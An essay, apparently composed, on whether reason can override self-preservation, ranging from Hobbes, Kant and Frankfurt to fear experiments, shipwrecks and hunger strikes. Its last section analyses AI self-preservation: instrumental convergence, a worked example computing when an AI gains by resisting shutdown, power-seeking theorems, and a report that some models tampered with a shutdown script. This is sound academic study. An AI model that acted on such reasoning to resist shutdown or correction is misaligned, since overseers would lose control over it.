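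Spinoza's claim that a free man would not break faith, even to escape immediate death, is harder to reconcile with his view that self-preservation is the foundation of virtue. He argues that if it were rational for one person to deceive, it would be rational for everyone, and people could then have no laws in common. Kant reasoned similarly a century later, and Spinoza would presumably reach the same verdict on the false witness. Spinoza could reconcile his two claims by saying that the free man preserves a life guided by reason, and not simply his body. The conatus would then be very different from whatever makes a rabbit run from a fox.

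In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that a promise not to resist death is void. He reasons that people give up a right only for some good to themselves, and nobody could expect any good from letting an attacker kill him. A man can agree that others may kill him if he breaks his word, but he cannot agree not to resist them. Hobbes adds that people by nature prefer the danger of death in resisting to certain death in not resisting. As evidence, he points out that armed men escort criminals to execution, even though the criminals consented to the law.

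The armed escort shows that a state can't rely on prisoners to go without resisting, but not that every prisoner would resist. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is awaiting execution when a friend offers to help him escape. He considers whether escaping would be right, decides that it wouldn't, and stays. Hobbes's legal conclusion might still be right, because a state could sensibly refuse to hold anyone to a promise not to resist even if a few people could keep it.

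Hobbes thought that people sometimes overcome the fear of death. He accepts that some keep their word out of pride, though he considers them too rare to rely on. In *De Cive* (1642) he writes that a son would rather die than kill his parent and live in infamy. In both cases one passion overrides another, so Hobbes is closer to Hume than his remarks about executions suggest.

### The Stoics

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, also started from self-preservation, but they thought reason could transform it. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives probably from the third century AD, reports their view that an animal's first impulse is to preserve itself. Chrysippus, an early head of the school, argued that nature was unlikely to create an animal and then make it hostile or indifferent to itself, so nature must have made it fond of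 itself. This was his explanation for why animals repel what harms them and accept what helps them. The Stoics thought pleasure comes only afterwards, as a by-product.

The Stoics held that plants maintain themselves without any impulse, while animals follow their impulses to find food. Human beings also acquire reason, and for them living naturally means living according to reason. The Stoics compared reason to a skilled worker, in a phrase often translated as "the craftsman of impulse". In this comparison, reason shapes impulses as a carpenter shapes wood, rather than fighting them.

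Hume's argument assumes that reason and impulse are separate, which the Stoics denied. They held that an adult has no impulse to act until the mind assents to the thought that the act is appropriate. On this view, terror is a mistaken judgement, and replacing that judgement through reasoning also changes the impulse. Hume would object that assent changes nothing unless we already care about something. The Stoics could answer that we have cared about ourselves since birth, and that reason changes what we take ourselves to be. Seneca writes in one of his letters that a human being is attached to himself as a rational being, not merely as an animal.

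Someone with this attachment might give up their life to avoid acting wrongly. Diogenes Laertius reports that the Stoic wise man would leave life for his country or his friends, or because of intolerable pain or incurable disease. If a person's self includes only what they ordinarily protect without thinking, then dying for their rational character is not just self-preservation. Even so, the wise man may not be overriding a drive to live. He makes no mistaken judgements and so does not fear death, and he may have no active drive left to act against. The Stoics also regarded almost everybody as unwise and therefore mad. Their theory is therefore more useful for explaining how training might remove the fear of death than for explaining how someone who is afraid can still act well.

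### Wanting not to want to live at any price

Suppose a woman in a police state once saw a neighbour betray a friend to save himself. She wants very much to live, but she also wants not to be someone who would do anything to live. She hopes that if the police come for her, the second wish will be stronger than the first.

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) provides terms for this. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as survive. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Wanting a particular desire to be the one that makes you act is a second-order volition, and Frankfurt thought that having such volitions makes a creature a person. A rabbit presumably has none. The woman's second-order volition is only that loyalty should move her if it conflicts with her wish to live, so she doesn't need that wish to disappear. If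 she betrays her friend, she will resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug despite wanting not to act on his craving.

A follower of Hume can accept all of this because it involves only desires, but for the same reason it isn't a case of reason overriding desire. Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions carelessly, and the woman might have picked hers up from a film without thinking about it. Second-order desires can also favour survival, as when a reckless soldier wishes he cared more about his own safety. Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order desires are just more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority. Frankfurt had suggested that a person can settle the matter by committing decisively to one desire, but this doesn't explain why the woman should commit to loyalty.

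Korsgaard gives reasoning a larger part in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. The woman's wish to live pushes her to talk to the police, but it becomes a reason to talk only if she endorses it on reflection (Korsgaard's "reflective endorsement"). Whether she endorses it depends on her "practical identity", a description under which she values herself, such as being a loyal friend. Korsgaard thinks that betraying one's deepest identity can be as bad as death or worse, which would explain why the woman might accept death instead.

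Hume would ask why the woman values being a loyal friend. If the answer is affection, her affection opposes her wish to live, and reflection only directs that affection. Korsgaard replies that we can give up particular identities but not the identity of a being that needs reasons to act. She argues that anyone who values anything must value this identity in themselves and, in the end, in other people too.

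Korsgaard's step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's is controversial. G. A. Cohen, replying in the same book, imagines a Mafioso who on reflection endorses a code of strength and honour that requires him to do terrible things. Similarly, a man proud of having survived everything might reflect carefully, endorse putting his own survival above all else, and betray his friend to stay alive. Korsgaard describes well how reasoning could defeat the wish to live, but she doesn't show that people who reflect will oppose it.

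### Disagreements about facts and about the word "reason"

Hume, Kant and Korsgaard could agree that the engineer was afraid, that he thought about the passengers, and that he would have left if he hadn't. They might still disagree about whether reason kept him there, because they use the word differently. Hume uses "reason" only for the discovery of what is true, so caring about the passengers cannot be part of it. Kant thinks reason also supplies rules for action. The Stoics thought it forms every impulse an adult has. Hobbes and Spinoza come close to making self-preservation part of what "reason" means. Hobbes, for example, defines a law of nature as a rule, found by reason, that forbids a man to destroy his own life.

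Kant and Hume also mean different things by "will". Kant defines it as the power to act on a conception of rules, whereas Hume, in *Of liberty and necessity*, means only an impression we feel when we knowingly do something. Observing the engineer could not show which definition is right.

Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether people sometimes refuse to save themselves at an innocent person's expense, and whether their reasoning affects what they choose. Another is whether a conclusion about what one ought to do can move someone who had no earlier desire that it would satisfy. Kant thought it could, and Hume disagreed. Testing this would require someone whose existing desires all favoured giving in, and nobody can list all of a person's desires, so this disagreement may never be settled.

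## What people do when survival conflicts with their judgement

Hume and Kant disagreed about what moves someone to give up a chance to survive. Psychologists and historians can find out whether people do give it up, and sometimes whether reasoning changed their choice. Such a choice is an override only if the drive to survive is active, the person acts against it, and they would not have done so without reasoning. Evidence on the third condition is scarce because most people who study courage have asked other questions.

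### Bringing a snake closer

Researchers can't put volunteers in mortal danger, so they use things that people fear but that are unlikely to hurt them. Nili, Goldberg and colleagues (2010), in *Fear thou not*, scanned the brains of people who were afraid of snakes while they decided how close to let a live 1.5-metre corn snake come. According to Scientific American's *Snakes in the MRI Machine*, the researchers strapped the snake to a box on a conveyor belt behind the volunteer's head, and the volunteer watched it in a mirror. Volunteers pressed one button to move the snake closer and another to move it away. For comparison, the researchers sometimes replaced the snake with a toy bear. They also tested people whose answers to a questionnaire showed little fear of snakes, according to Weizmann Institute of Science's *Brave Brains* (2010).

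The volunteers rated how afraid they felt, and electrodes measured how much they sweated. People tended to send the snake away when they reported strong fear and also sweated a lot. When they brought it closer, they had usually either reported strong fear but sweated little, or sweated a lot but reported little fear. *Snakes in a brain scanner!* (Jarrett, 2010) warns that a therapist who uses sweating to measure fear might think a phobic patient was cured when the patient was still afraid and being brave.

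The subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small region deep in the front of the brain, was more active when people brought the snake closer, and the more fear they overcame, the more active it was. According to NeuWrite West's *Your Courageous Brain*, its activity rose once volunteers saw where the snake was and stayed high until they pressed the button. It fell quickly when they gave in to their fear. On the trials where people overcame their fear, activity in the amygdala dropped as the fear increased. Nili and colleagues propose that the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex quietens the amygdala, calming the body and letting the person act.

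Volunteers who brought the snake closer while reporting strong fear meet the first two conditions, at least for one of the fears that make up the drive to survive. They presumably knew that the researchers would not let the snake hurt them. But the researchers had told everyone to do their best to bring it close, so a volunteer might have thought about her fear and decided not to act on it, or she might just have wanted to do well. The researchers defined courage as voluntary action opposed to what ongoing fear promotes, which doesn't require reasoning. They could have tested whether reasoning helped by giving volunteers a memory task during half the trials. If volunteers sent the snake away more often in those trials, reasoning had probably been helping them bring it closer, although the task might also distract them from their fear.

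The amygdala result is hard to interpret. *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, a later scanning experiment with a live snake, found that people's fear rose as the snake came closer. Their fear ratings averaged 4.6 with the snake and 0.3 with a plant. Greater fear went with more activity in the brainstem's defence circuits but less in the amygdala. Low amygdala activity may therefore be common in people who are very afraid of a nearby snake, whether or not they are overcoming the fear.

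### Helping someone else at the risk of a shock

Vieira, Olsson and Shackman (2022), in *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans*, found signs that the brain's defences may help a rescuer act, so rescuers may not need to overcome fear first. They scanned 49 volunteers as each watched what looked like a live video of another participant but was a recording of someone working with the researchers. A yellow circle on the screen meant that one electric shock was coming, and a red circle meant two. If the volunteer chose not to help, the other person always got the shocks and the volunteer got none. If the volunteer helped, there was about a 70% chance that both would get the shocks and a 30% chance that neither would.

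The volunteers had to decide either early, with the shock still several seconds away, or just before it. When they decided early, three regions that produce rapid defensive reactions, including the periaqueductal gray, were more active before decisions to help. The hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which are more important for planning around distant threats, were more active before refusals. People also helped more often if patterns of activity in their left amygdala closely matched how threatened they felt. Patterns that matched the other person's distress did not predict helping, and people who scored higher for empathic concern helped less, though the sample was too small to put much weight on this. Vieira and colleagues conclude that defensive responses may enable people to help someone in danger, so people may not need to override them.

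If so, a rescuer might fail the second condition, because the drive that normally protects her would be pushing her to help. But the scans have a simpler explanation. Only helpers risked a shock, so volunteers who had decided to help may have been bracing for one. That would make their defensive brain regions more active even if those regions did not influence the decision.

The instructions also make refusals harder to interpret. To get enough refusals to analyse, the researchers told volunteers that they could help only a set number of times and should balance helping with not helping. Someone might therefore have refused because he had helped on the last two trials. The researchers think these instructions may explain why they could not repeat the main behavioural result of their earlier, larger study, in which people helped more when the shock was imminent. The main comparison also counted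 button presses on safe trials as refusals, even though nobody could get a shock on those trials. A second analysis left these presses out, but it could use only 28 of the volunteers. It confirmed the results for one defensive region, the insula, and for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but not for the periaqueductal gray.

The region that Nili and colleagues linked to courage lies within the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which was more active in the shock experiment when people refused to help. The results may differ because parts of this area do different things, or because the brain responds differently to snakes and shocks. Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues (2023), in *Human threat circuits*, found partly different activity in the amygdala and hypothalamus when women expected a painful shock, a video of an attacking bear or a video of a man with a knife. Nobody can yet tell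 from a brain scan whether a person is overriding a fear.

### Panic without an amygdala

Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman known as S.M. She felt almost no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films. According to Live Science's *Women with No Fear Feel Panic in Experiments*, she was also unafraid when attackers threatened her with a knife and with a gun. Like the dodo that stood still in front of a sailor, she had no fear to override, though a witness might have called her brave.

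In a 2013 study, Justin Feinstein of the University of Iowa and his colleagues asked S.M., two other patients and twelve healthy people to inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, which makes people feel short of air, through a mask. The researchers expected the patients to stay calm, because the amygdala can detect carbon dioxide and set off panic. Instead, all three patients panicked, compared with three of the twelve healthy people, and S.M. felt fear for the first time since childhood. The patients gasped, looked distressed and tried to get away from the mask. Afterwards they said they had been scared of suffocating and dying, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"*.

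*Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues, 2016) reports a later test in which the other two patients, identical twins, were given a drug that makes the heart race and can cause breathlessness. Both became anxious, but only one had a panic attack. The other felt no breathlessness. Four of fifteen healthy women panicked on the same dose. The sisters' different reactions suggest that breathlessness may be an important part of what triggers panic, although two people are too few to be sure.

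None of the patients had any reason to resist the panic, so these experiments don't test whether reasoning can override it. They do suggest that the first condition should be checked separately for each fear, because the drive to survive includes several fears with partly separate causes in the brain, and someone who lacks one may have another in full. For example, S.M.'s calm in front of a gunman is no evidence that she would stay calm in a room filling with smoke.

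### Holding one's breath

Some protective reflexes override almost any decision to resist them. *Breath-holding and its breakpoint* (Parkes, 2006) explains that healthy people normally can't hold their breath until they lose consciousness, because an involuntary mechanism makes them breathe first. According to the review's abstract, the brain's breathing rhythm continues throughout, and the person only keeps it from moving the chest. The exact trigger for the breath that ends the hold is unknown. In *So what does cause the breakpoint of breath-holding?*, Parkes suspects sensors in the diaphragm.

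Trained divers can decide to keep holding their breath for a while after the reflex to breathe begins. Hubbard, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Respiratory system responses to a maximal apnoea*, divide a long breath-hold into two roughly equal phases. Elite divers find the first effortless. In the second, the breathing muscles contract involuntarily while the diver keeps the throat closed, and the contractions get stronger and more frequent until the diver takes a breath. *The application of breath-holding in sports* attributes the length of this second phase as much to willpower as to the body's chemistry. Training can extend the time divers resist, but the reflex normally makes them breathe eventually. Sometimes, though, divers black out before they breathe, and in water this can kill even experienced ones.

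When someone gasps for air after resolving not to, the decision has stopped controlling their muscles. They have not changed their mind or reasoned badly. This matters for judging people who give in to terror in other situations, because their failure may reflect the strength of a reflex more than their convictions. The engineer in the flooding compartment has an easier task, because he can control his legs for as long as he can bear to stay.

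### The Titanic, the Lusitania and other shipwrecks

The *Titanic* took two hours and forty minutes to sink in April 1912. The *Lusitania* sank in eighteen minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in May 1915. Both were large British liners, and most of the people on board each ship died. Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the survivors in 2010. They found that women and children were much more likely than men to survive on the *Titanic*, while young adults of both sexes were the most likely to survive on the *Lusitania*. The three economists suggest that passengers on the *Lusitania* had time only to follow an impulse to flee, whereas the *Titanic* sank slowly enough for social norms, such as letting women and children go first, to re-emerge.

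Survival rates from the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania* can't by themselves show that time to think helps people act against their drive to survive, because they don't record people's choices. The *Lusitania* tilted so sharply that the crew could launch only a few of its lifeboats, and young adults may have survived more often because they were strong enough to swim and hold on to wreckage. On the *Titanic*, the captain had ordered women and children into the boats first, and an officer fired warning shots to keep men back. Some of the early boats left half empty because passengers thought the ship was safer, so some men who stayed on deck may have been trying to save themselves.

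In 2012, two Swedish economists, Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson, studied eighteen shipwrecks from three centuries, involving more than 15,000 people. They found no link between how long a ship took to sink and women's survival relative to men's. Women had a clear advantage in only two of the wrecks, the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead*, a troopship that sank off South Africa in 1852. In the wrecks other than the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*, about 61% of the crew survived, compared with 37% of male passengers, 27% of women and 15% of children. Women did better when the captain ordered the men to give them priority, so what looked like chivalry on the *Titanic* was probably in large part obedience to the captain.

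Elinder and Erixson's summary of human behaviour in shipwrecks, "every man for himself", goes too far. Men may have survived more often because they were stronger or swam better, and a man who tried to help others could still have outlived them. But the data do undermine the claim that people given an extra two hours before a ship sinks will generally put others first.

Testimony about particular people is more useful for judging whether reasoning overrode the drive to survive. Survivors of the *Titanic* reported that Isidor Straus, an elderly co-owner of Macy's department store, refused a place in a lifeboat because he would not go before the other men. He had time to think, gave a reason, and kept to it when others tried to persuade him. He may well have met all three conditions. But he might also have refused out of a lifelong sense of honour, without needing to reflect, and he died in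 the sinking, so nobody could ask him.

### Rescuers who act before they think

The Carnegie Hero Fund gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who knowingly risk their lives to save others. Its rules exclude most professional rescuers and most rescues of close relatives, so the typical recipient has saved someone outside the family.

In 2014 David Rand and Ziv Epstein collected published interviews with 51 people who had received the Carnegie Hero Medal for rescuing others, and asked about 300 people to judge whether each rescuer had acted on intuition or after deliberation. The raters judged most of the decisions to be highly intuitive, on a par with a set of statements describing snap decisions, even when the rescuer had had time to stop and think.

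Taken at face value, these accounts fail the third condition. Some probably fail the first as well, because a rescuer who notices the danger only afterwards had little active fear to oppose. But memories of an emergency are unreliable, and "I just did it" is also what a modest person is expected to say. The sample also includes only people who received medals, so it leaves out anyone who stopped to think and stayed on the bank, or who stopped to think and then went in unseen. Rand and Epstein show that people can risk their lives for others without reflecting, but not how often reflection makes the difference.

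In *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations*, Buchanan and Preston (2014) argue that the brain circuits that make mammals retrieve and protect their helpless young can also respond to a stranger in distress, which would explain why a rescuer might not hesitate. On their account, people rush in when they feel confident and know what to do, and hang back when they are afraid or don't know how to help. A strong swimmer who sees a child in a lake is therefore more likely to act than a weak one, even if both would agree on what they ought to do.

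### Training, habit and loyalty

Buchanan and Preston describe experiments in which both rodents and people relied more on habit and less on flexible thinking when under stress. A firefighter who has practised entering smoke-filled buildings may go in out of habit when the alarm sounds. Practice may also have reduced her fear.

Reasoning could still have made the difference earlier. Suppose the firefighter thought hard about the danger before she joined, decided the work was worth it, and trained so that she would not have to decide again each time. If she is still afraid when she goes in, and would have fled without that earlier decision, she meets all three conditions. If she joined because her father and brothers were firefighters, and has never thought about it, she doesn't meet them. An observer at the fire would see the same behaviour in both cases. Training can also serve self-preservation,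 and it may be one reason so many of the crew survived in the shipwrecks Elinder and Erixson studied.

Loyalty to a group can explain much of the self-sacrifice that people attribute to principle. The psychologist William Swann and colleagues tested this in 2014 with imaginary dilemmas in which a person could save five compatriots only by dying. In one experiment, more than 90% of people agreed that sacrificing oneself was moral, but those who said they would do it were mainly people who felt "fused" with their country, as if it were part of themselves. When the researchers made people answer quickly, the strongly fused became more willing to sacrifice themselves and the others became less willing.

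The answers of the strongly fused suggest that they did not need to reflect, and that loyalty had led them to protect more than themselves. Having time to think made participants with weaker ties more willing to choose death. They were also more willing when the sacrifice would save more people, while the strongly fused took little account of the number. So reasoning seems to have influenced some participants. But everyone knew that nobody would die, and people do not have to resist an active survival drive to say they would give up their lives.

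### Why a suicidal crisis is a poor example

Suicide rarely fits the definition of an override, though it may look like the clearest case of one. Many suicidal crises are short, which leaves people little time to consider their motives. In a 2009 study by Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues of people in hospital after a suicide attempt, nearly half said that the crisis had developed within minutes.

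Distress also narrows people's thinking, an effect the psychologist Edwin Shneidman called constriction. A person in great emotional pain may see only two possibilities, that the pain will go on for ever or that they will die, and lose sight of others that would have been obvious a week earlier. It also becomes harder to remember feeling better. Depression can add the false belief that other people would be better off without them, which de Catanzaro took too seriously in his hypothesis. A person's arguments in this state are usually a product of the pain, and are closer to rationalisation than to reflective reasoning.

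Most people in a crisis still partly want to live, and that wish usually grows stronger again. About nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. If they had reached a settled conclusion through reflection, far more would presumably have kept to it. Crises pass, and treatment and company help. Anyone who is having thoughts of suicide can call a crisis line or emergency services, or tell a doctor or someone they trust.

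### How the will to live changes near death

The will to live can also rise and fall in people dying of an illness. In a 1999 study, Harvey Chochinov and colleagues asked 168 patients with terminal cancer in a palliative care unit to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. Each patient's largest change averaged about 33 points within twelve hours and about 68 within thirty days. The typical change was under 10 points, so most patients were fairly steady most of the time, though some changed a great deal.

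Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and a poor sense of wellbeing best predicted a weaker will to live, and their relative importance changed as patients neared death. Doctors can often relieve all four. A patient who says on Monday that she no longer wants to live may feel differently on Tuesday because treatment has eased her breathlessness, even though she has heard no new argument.

Chochinov's results make it harder to interpret a dying patient's decision to stop treatment. If her will to live is very low that day, she may have no active drive to override, and her refusal would fail the first condition however carefully she argued for it. A refusal she repeats for weeks, on good days as well as bad ones, is much better evidence that her reasoning overrode the drive. Only patients well enough to fill in the ratings could take part, so the study provides less evidence about the last days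 of life.

### Refusing treatment and refusing food

Long, deliberate refusals are the closest people come to overriding self-preservation by reasoning. English law, like that of many other countries, lets adults refuse treatment that would keep them alive and distinguishes this from suicide. The patient must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a decision. Passing this test shows that she can reason about the choice, but her decision may not come from that reasoning. She may refuse surgery mainly because she is terrified of it.

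Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions are a clearer case, because most of them badly want to live. They typically accept every other treatment. They refuse transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them, and many carry a card that records this refusal years before they need it. The evidence that this belief causes the refusal is unusually good, since patients with the same injuries who don't share it nearly always accept blood.

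How a particular Jehovah's Witness came to the belief remains uncertain. Someone who converted as an adult, after studying the doctrine and thinking about what it might cost, could meet all three conditions. Someone who grew up with it may never have questioned it. Members who willingly accept blood also risk losing family and friends, so doctors try to speak to the patient alone. If she still refuses when nobody from her congregation could find out, fear of losing family and friends is a less likely explanation.

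Hunger strikers have to keep renewing their decision. In 1981, republican prisoners in Northern Ireland refused food to demand recognition as political prisoners, and ten of them died. They wanted concessions, not death, but they knew they might die and had explained their reasons at length. They resisted the drive to survive for weeks, though they could have ended the strike at any meal, so impulse is a very poor explanation for what they did.

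Loyalty could also explain why prisoners in the 1981 Irish hunger strike kept refusing food. They joined the strike one after another, and once the first had died, anyone who stopped would have felt that he was letting down dead friends. Under the Declaration of Malta, the World Medical Association's guidance on hunger strikes, doctors should talk to each striker in private because other prisoners may be putting pressure on him. Some of the strikers probably would have continued without any argument about political status, though for others the argument may have been essential. The strike ended after several families made it clear that they would ask doctors to treat their sons.

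Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer with a wife and young daughters, refused to fight for Nazi Germany in 1943, although his neighbours, his priest and his bishop had all advised him to serve. He wrote out his reasons for thinking the war unjust, and he kept to them during months in prison when agreeing to fight could have saved him. A military court sentenced him to death and he was executed that August. His letters show that he longed to go home. Loyalty can hardly explain his refusal, because no group expected it of him, and he had no training for such a choice. He would almost certainly have served, as other men in his village did, if he had not concluded that the war was unjust.

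Jägerstätter's case therefore meets all three conditions about as well as historical evidence allows, and it closely resembles Kant's example of the man who refuses to bear false witness. A follower of Hume could still attribute Jägerstätter's refusal to a desire, because he was devout and wanted to save his soul. He may have thought of this as preserving himself. But he acted against the ordinary drive to protect the body, which would have led him to go home to his farm.

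## Why almost any goal could give an AI a reason to stay running

Jägerstätter had to act against an inherited fear of death. An AI system could lack this fear and still try to stop people switching it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, summarizes it in a line quoted by Human Progress: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

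Bostrom combines the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. We therefore can't work out what a very intelligent machine's final goal would be, but we might still predict which goals it would pursue as a means to that end. Omohundro lists four: becoming more efficient, keeping its goals unchanged, acquiring resources, and avoiding destruction or shutdown. He calls them "drives", by which he means only tendencies that a system will have unless something counteracts them.

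### The premises and a worked example

The argument about shutdown needs four premises:

- the AI has a goal about the future;
- it expects to achieve the goal better if it keeps running;
- it can affect whether it keeps running;
- nothing else it values outweighs this.

Suppose a company asks an AI to build a database overnight. Finishing the task has a value of 10 to the AI, where the number measures only how much the outcome counts in its choices. There is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Preventing this would lower that value by 1, perhaps because the AI would have to take time away from the work. The AI can expect 10 − 1 = 9 if it prevents the shutdown and 0.7 × 10 = 7 if it allows it, so by this measure it should prevent the shutdown.

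Now suppose that a successor would take over after a shutdown and finish the database with probability 0.95. Allowing the shutdown is then worth 7 + (0.3 × 0.95 × 10) = 9.85, which is more than 9, and the AI no longer has a reason to resist. More generally, if *V* is the value of the task, *p* the chance of shutdown, *q* the chance that a successor would finish and *c* the cost of prevention, the AI should resist only when

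*pV*(1 − *q*) > *c*.

If the other figures stay the same, the AI loses this reason to stay running when a successor has more than a two-thirds chance of finishing the task. A self-preservation drive is very different, since few people would agree to die because a colleague could finish their work.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

The argument is supposed to hold for "almost any" goal, but that phrase is vague. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes it precise for a simplified kind of world called a Markov decision process. Such a world has a limited number of states, and the agent moves between them by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward.

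The smallest useful example has two possible first moves:

```
Start --- left ----> Off
  |
  +------ right ---> Room ---> A
                       |
                       +-----> B
```

Suppose an agent can go left, which turns it off for good, or right, where it can choose to end up in state A or state B. It cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so only the state where it ends up matters. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to Off, A and B in six possible orders. The agent should go left in the two orders where Off has the highest reward, and right in the other four. If going right led to 99 possible end states instead of two, Off would be best in 1% of the possible orders.

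Turner and colleagues generalise this way of counting. They take any reward function and swap its rewards between states in every possible way. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, it is true in at least as many of the swapped versions as it is false. They prove that, for agents that maximise average reward, most reward functions make it best to avoid any given state the agent can't leave, as long as it could settle somewhere else. The proof pairs each version in which Off is the best place to end with one in which A is best, by swapping the rewards of Off and A. Further versions in which B is best are left unpaired.

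They also define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged across many different goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off can expect a reward of 0.5, while one that can still choose between A and B can expect two-thirds. Staying on gives an agent more power in this sense because it keeps more options open.

The proof treats Off like any other state, except that the agent can't leave it. The same reasoning implies that a robot maximising its average reward will tend not to stay forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room, though it may well cross it. Turner and colleagues also apply the theorem to Pac-Man. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, most reward functions favour going right, even though most of them are very different from the game's own scoring.

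### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem depends on the agent looking far ahead. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare Off with Room, and each would be equally likely to have the higher reward. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything about its situation. They expect their conclusions to carry over, but acknowledge they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

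Counting reward functions does not show how likely each one is. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they could choose one of the minority for which shutdown is best. Turner and colleagues accept this, though they think such goals may be hard to specify. The action that leads to more power also isn't always the best one for most goals. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power (three-quarters against two-thirds) is best for only a third of goals.

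*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It assumes only that changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes, so its results cover many more systems. But they still don't show what a particular trained system is aiming at. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking in trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward function used in training. They may not, because training rewards whatever behaviour scores well. Similarly, a child whose parents pay her to practise the piano may end up wanting money, music or her parents' approval, or may practise out of habit.

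### Whether AI systems have the right kind of goal

Boudry's Human Progress essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, which objects to comparing AI systems with evolved organisms, disputes the premise about goals. Boudry points out that a chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense, and that its goal is limited to one game or even one move. Even when it is about to give checkmate, no chess program tries to stop anyone from unplugging it.

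This example is weaker than it seems, because a chess program calculates only with positions on the board and so can't consider an off switch or do anything about one. Whatever its goal, it doesn't meet the premise that the system can affect whether it keeps running. A robot that played chess with a mechanical arm and could predict what people in the room would do might behave differently.

The conditional goals that Boudry recommends may or may not remove an AI's reason to resist shutdown, depending on how the system scores its options. An AI that has to sort as many emails as possible while it is running can sort more by running for longer. But if it only has to sort emails as well as it can in whatever time it has, it gains nothing from extra time.

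He also suggests an explicit rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero. In the database example without a successor, resisting would then be worth −1 and allowing the shutdown 7, so the AI should allow it. But the rule would have to catch resistance often enough. If it catches resistance with probability *d*, resisting is worth 10(1 − *d*) − 1, which is less than 7 only if *d* is above 0.2. If the chance of shutdown were 0.9, allowing it would be worth only 1, and the rule would have to catch more than 80% of resistance.

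Boudry is right that developers can choose goals that give an AI no reason to resist shutdown, and that it would be foolish to choose other goals on purpose. But Omohundro and Bostrom worried that developers would give an AI a reason to resist by accident. Boudry also claims that today's language models are completely indifferent to shutdown, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that some models tampered with a shutdown script to finish their maths problems.

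### Whether survival is worth the trouble

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Survival may likewise be useful to an AI but not worth the effort. If preventing the shutdown in the first version of the database example reduced the AI's payoff by 4 instead of 1, the AI could expect only 6 from preventing it and 7 from allowing it.

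Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents her desires by assigning each possible course of events an independent random number. He proves that in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. So if she has to choose between being off and staying on, with no further choices to follow, the odds are even.

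This doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues, because Sia's odds change when further choices follow. In the small tree, going left gets her Off, while going right gets her whichever of A and B she likes better. The higher of two random numbers is higher than a third two times out of three. Gallow also finds this bias towards keeping choices open, but denies that it is a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With an invented limit of five rounds, she has six possible plans, five of which begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to choose each plan, she will probably risk her life.

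The roulette example shows that keeping choices open can be dangerous. The example matters less for shutdown, because an AI that accepts immediate shutdown has no further choices.

Gallow finds two more biases. Sia will tend to prefer acts whose results are more predictable, which could favour either survival or shutdown. She will also tend to keep her present desires, because her later choices would then be based on what she wants now. The biases can conflict. In an online discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that power-seeking plans are favoured because there are more of them but disfavoured because they leave more to chance, and says he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular case. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains grains of truth but is mostly false.

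Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that Gallow's result depends on total ignorance of the AI's goals, and they regard the question as still open. Under Gallow's assumption, learning that Sia loves a world with 1,000 paperclips is no evidence about whether she would like one with 1,001. The goals that developers try to give AI systems are more orderly, and an AI can usually advance them only while it is running. The assumption is fair to use against anyone who claims to predict the behaviour of a wholly unknown mind, but much less fair to use against the database example.

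*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Gallow's and Bostrom's. It argues that the thesis is partly true but probably doesn't predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, presumably because that much power would help with almost any goal.

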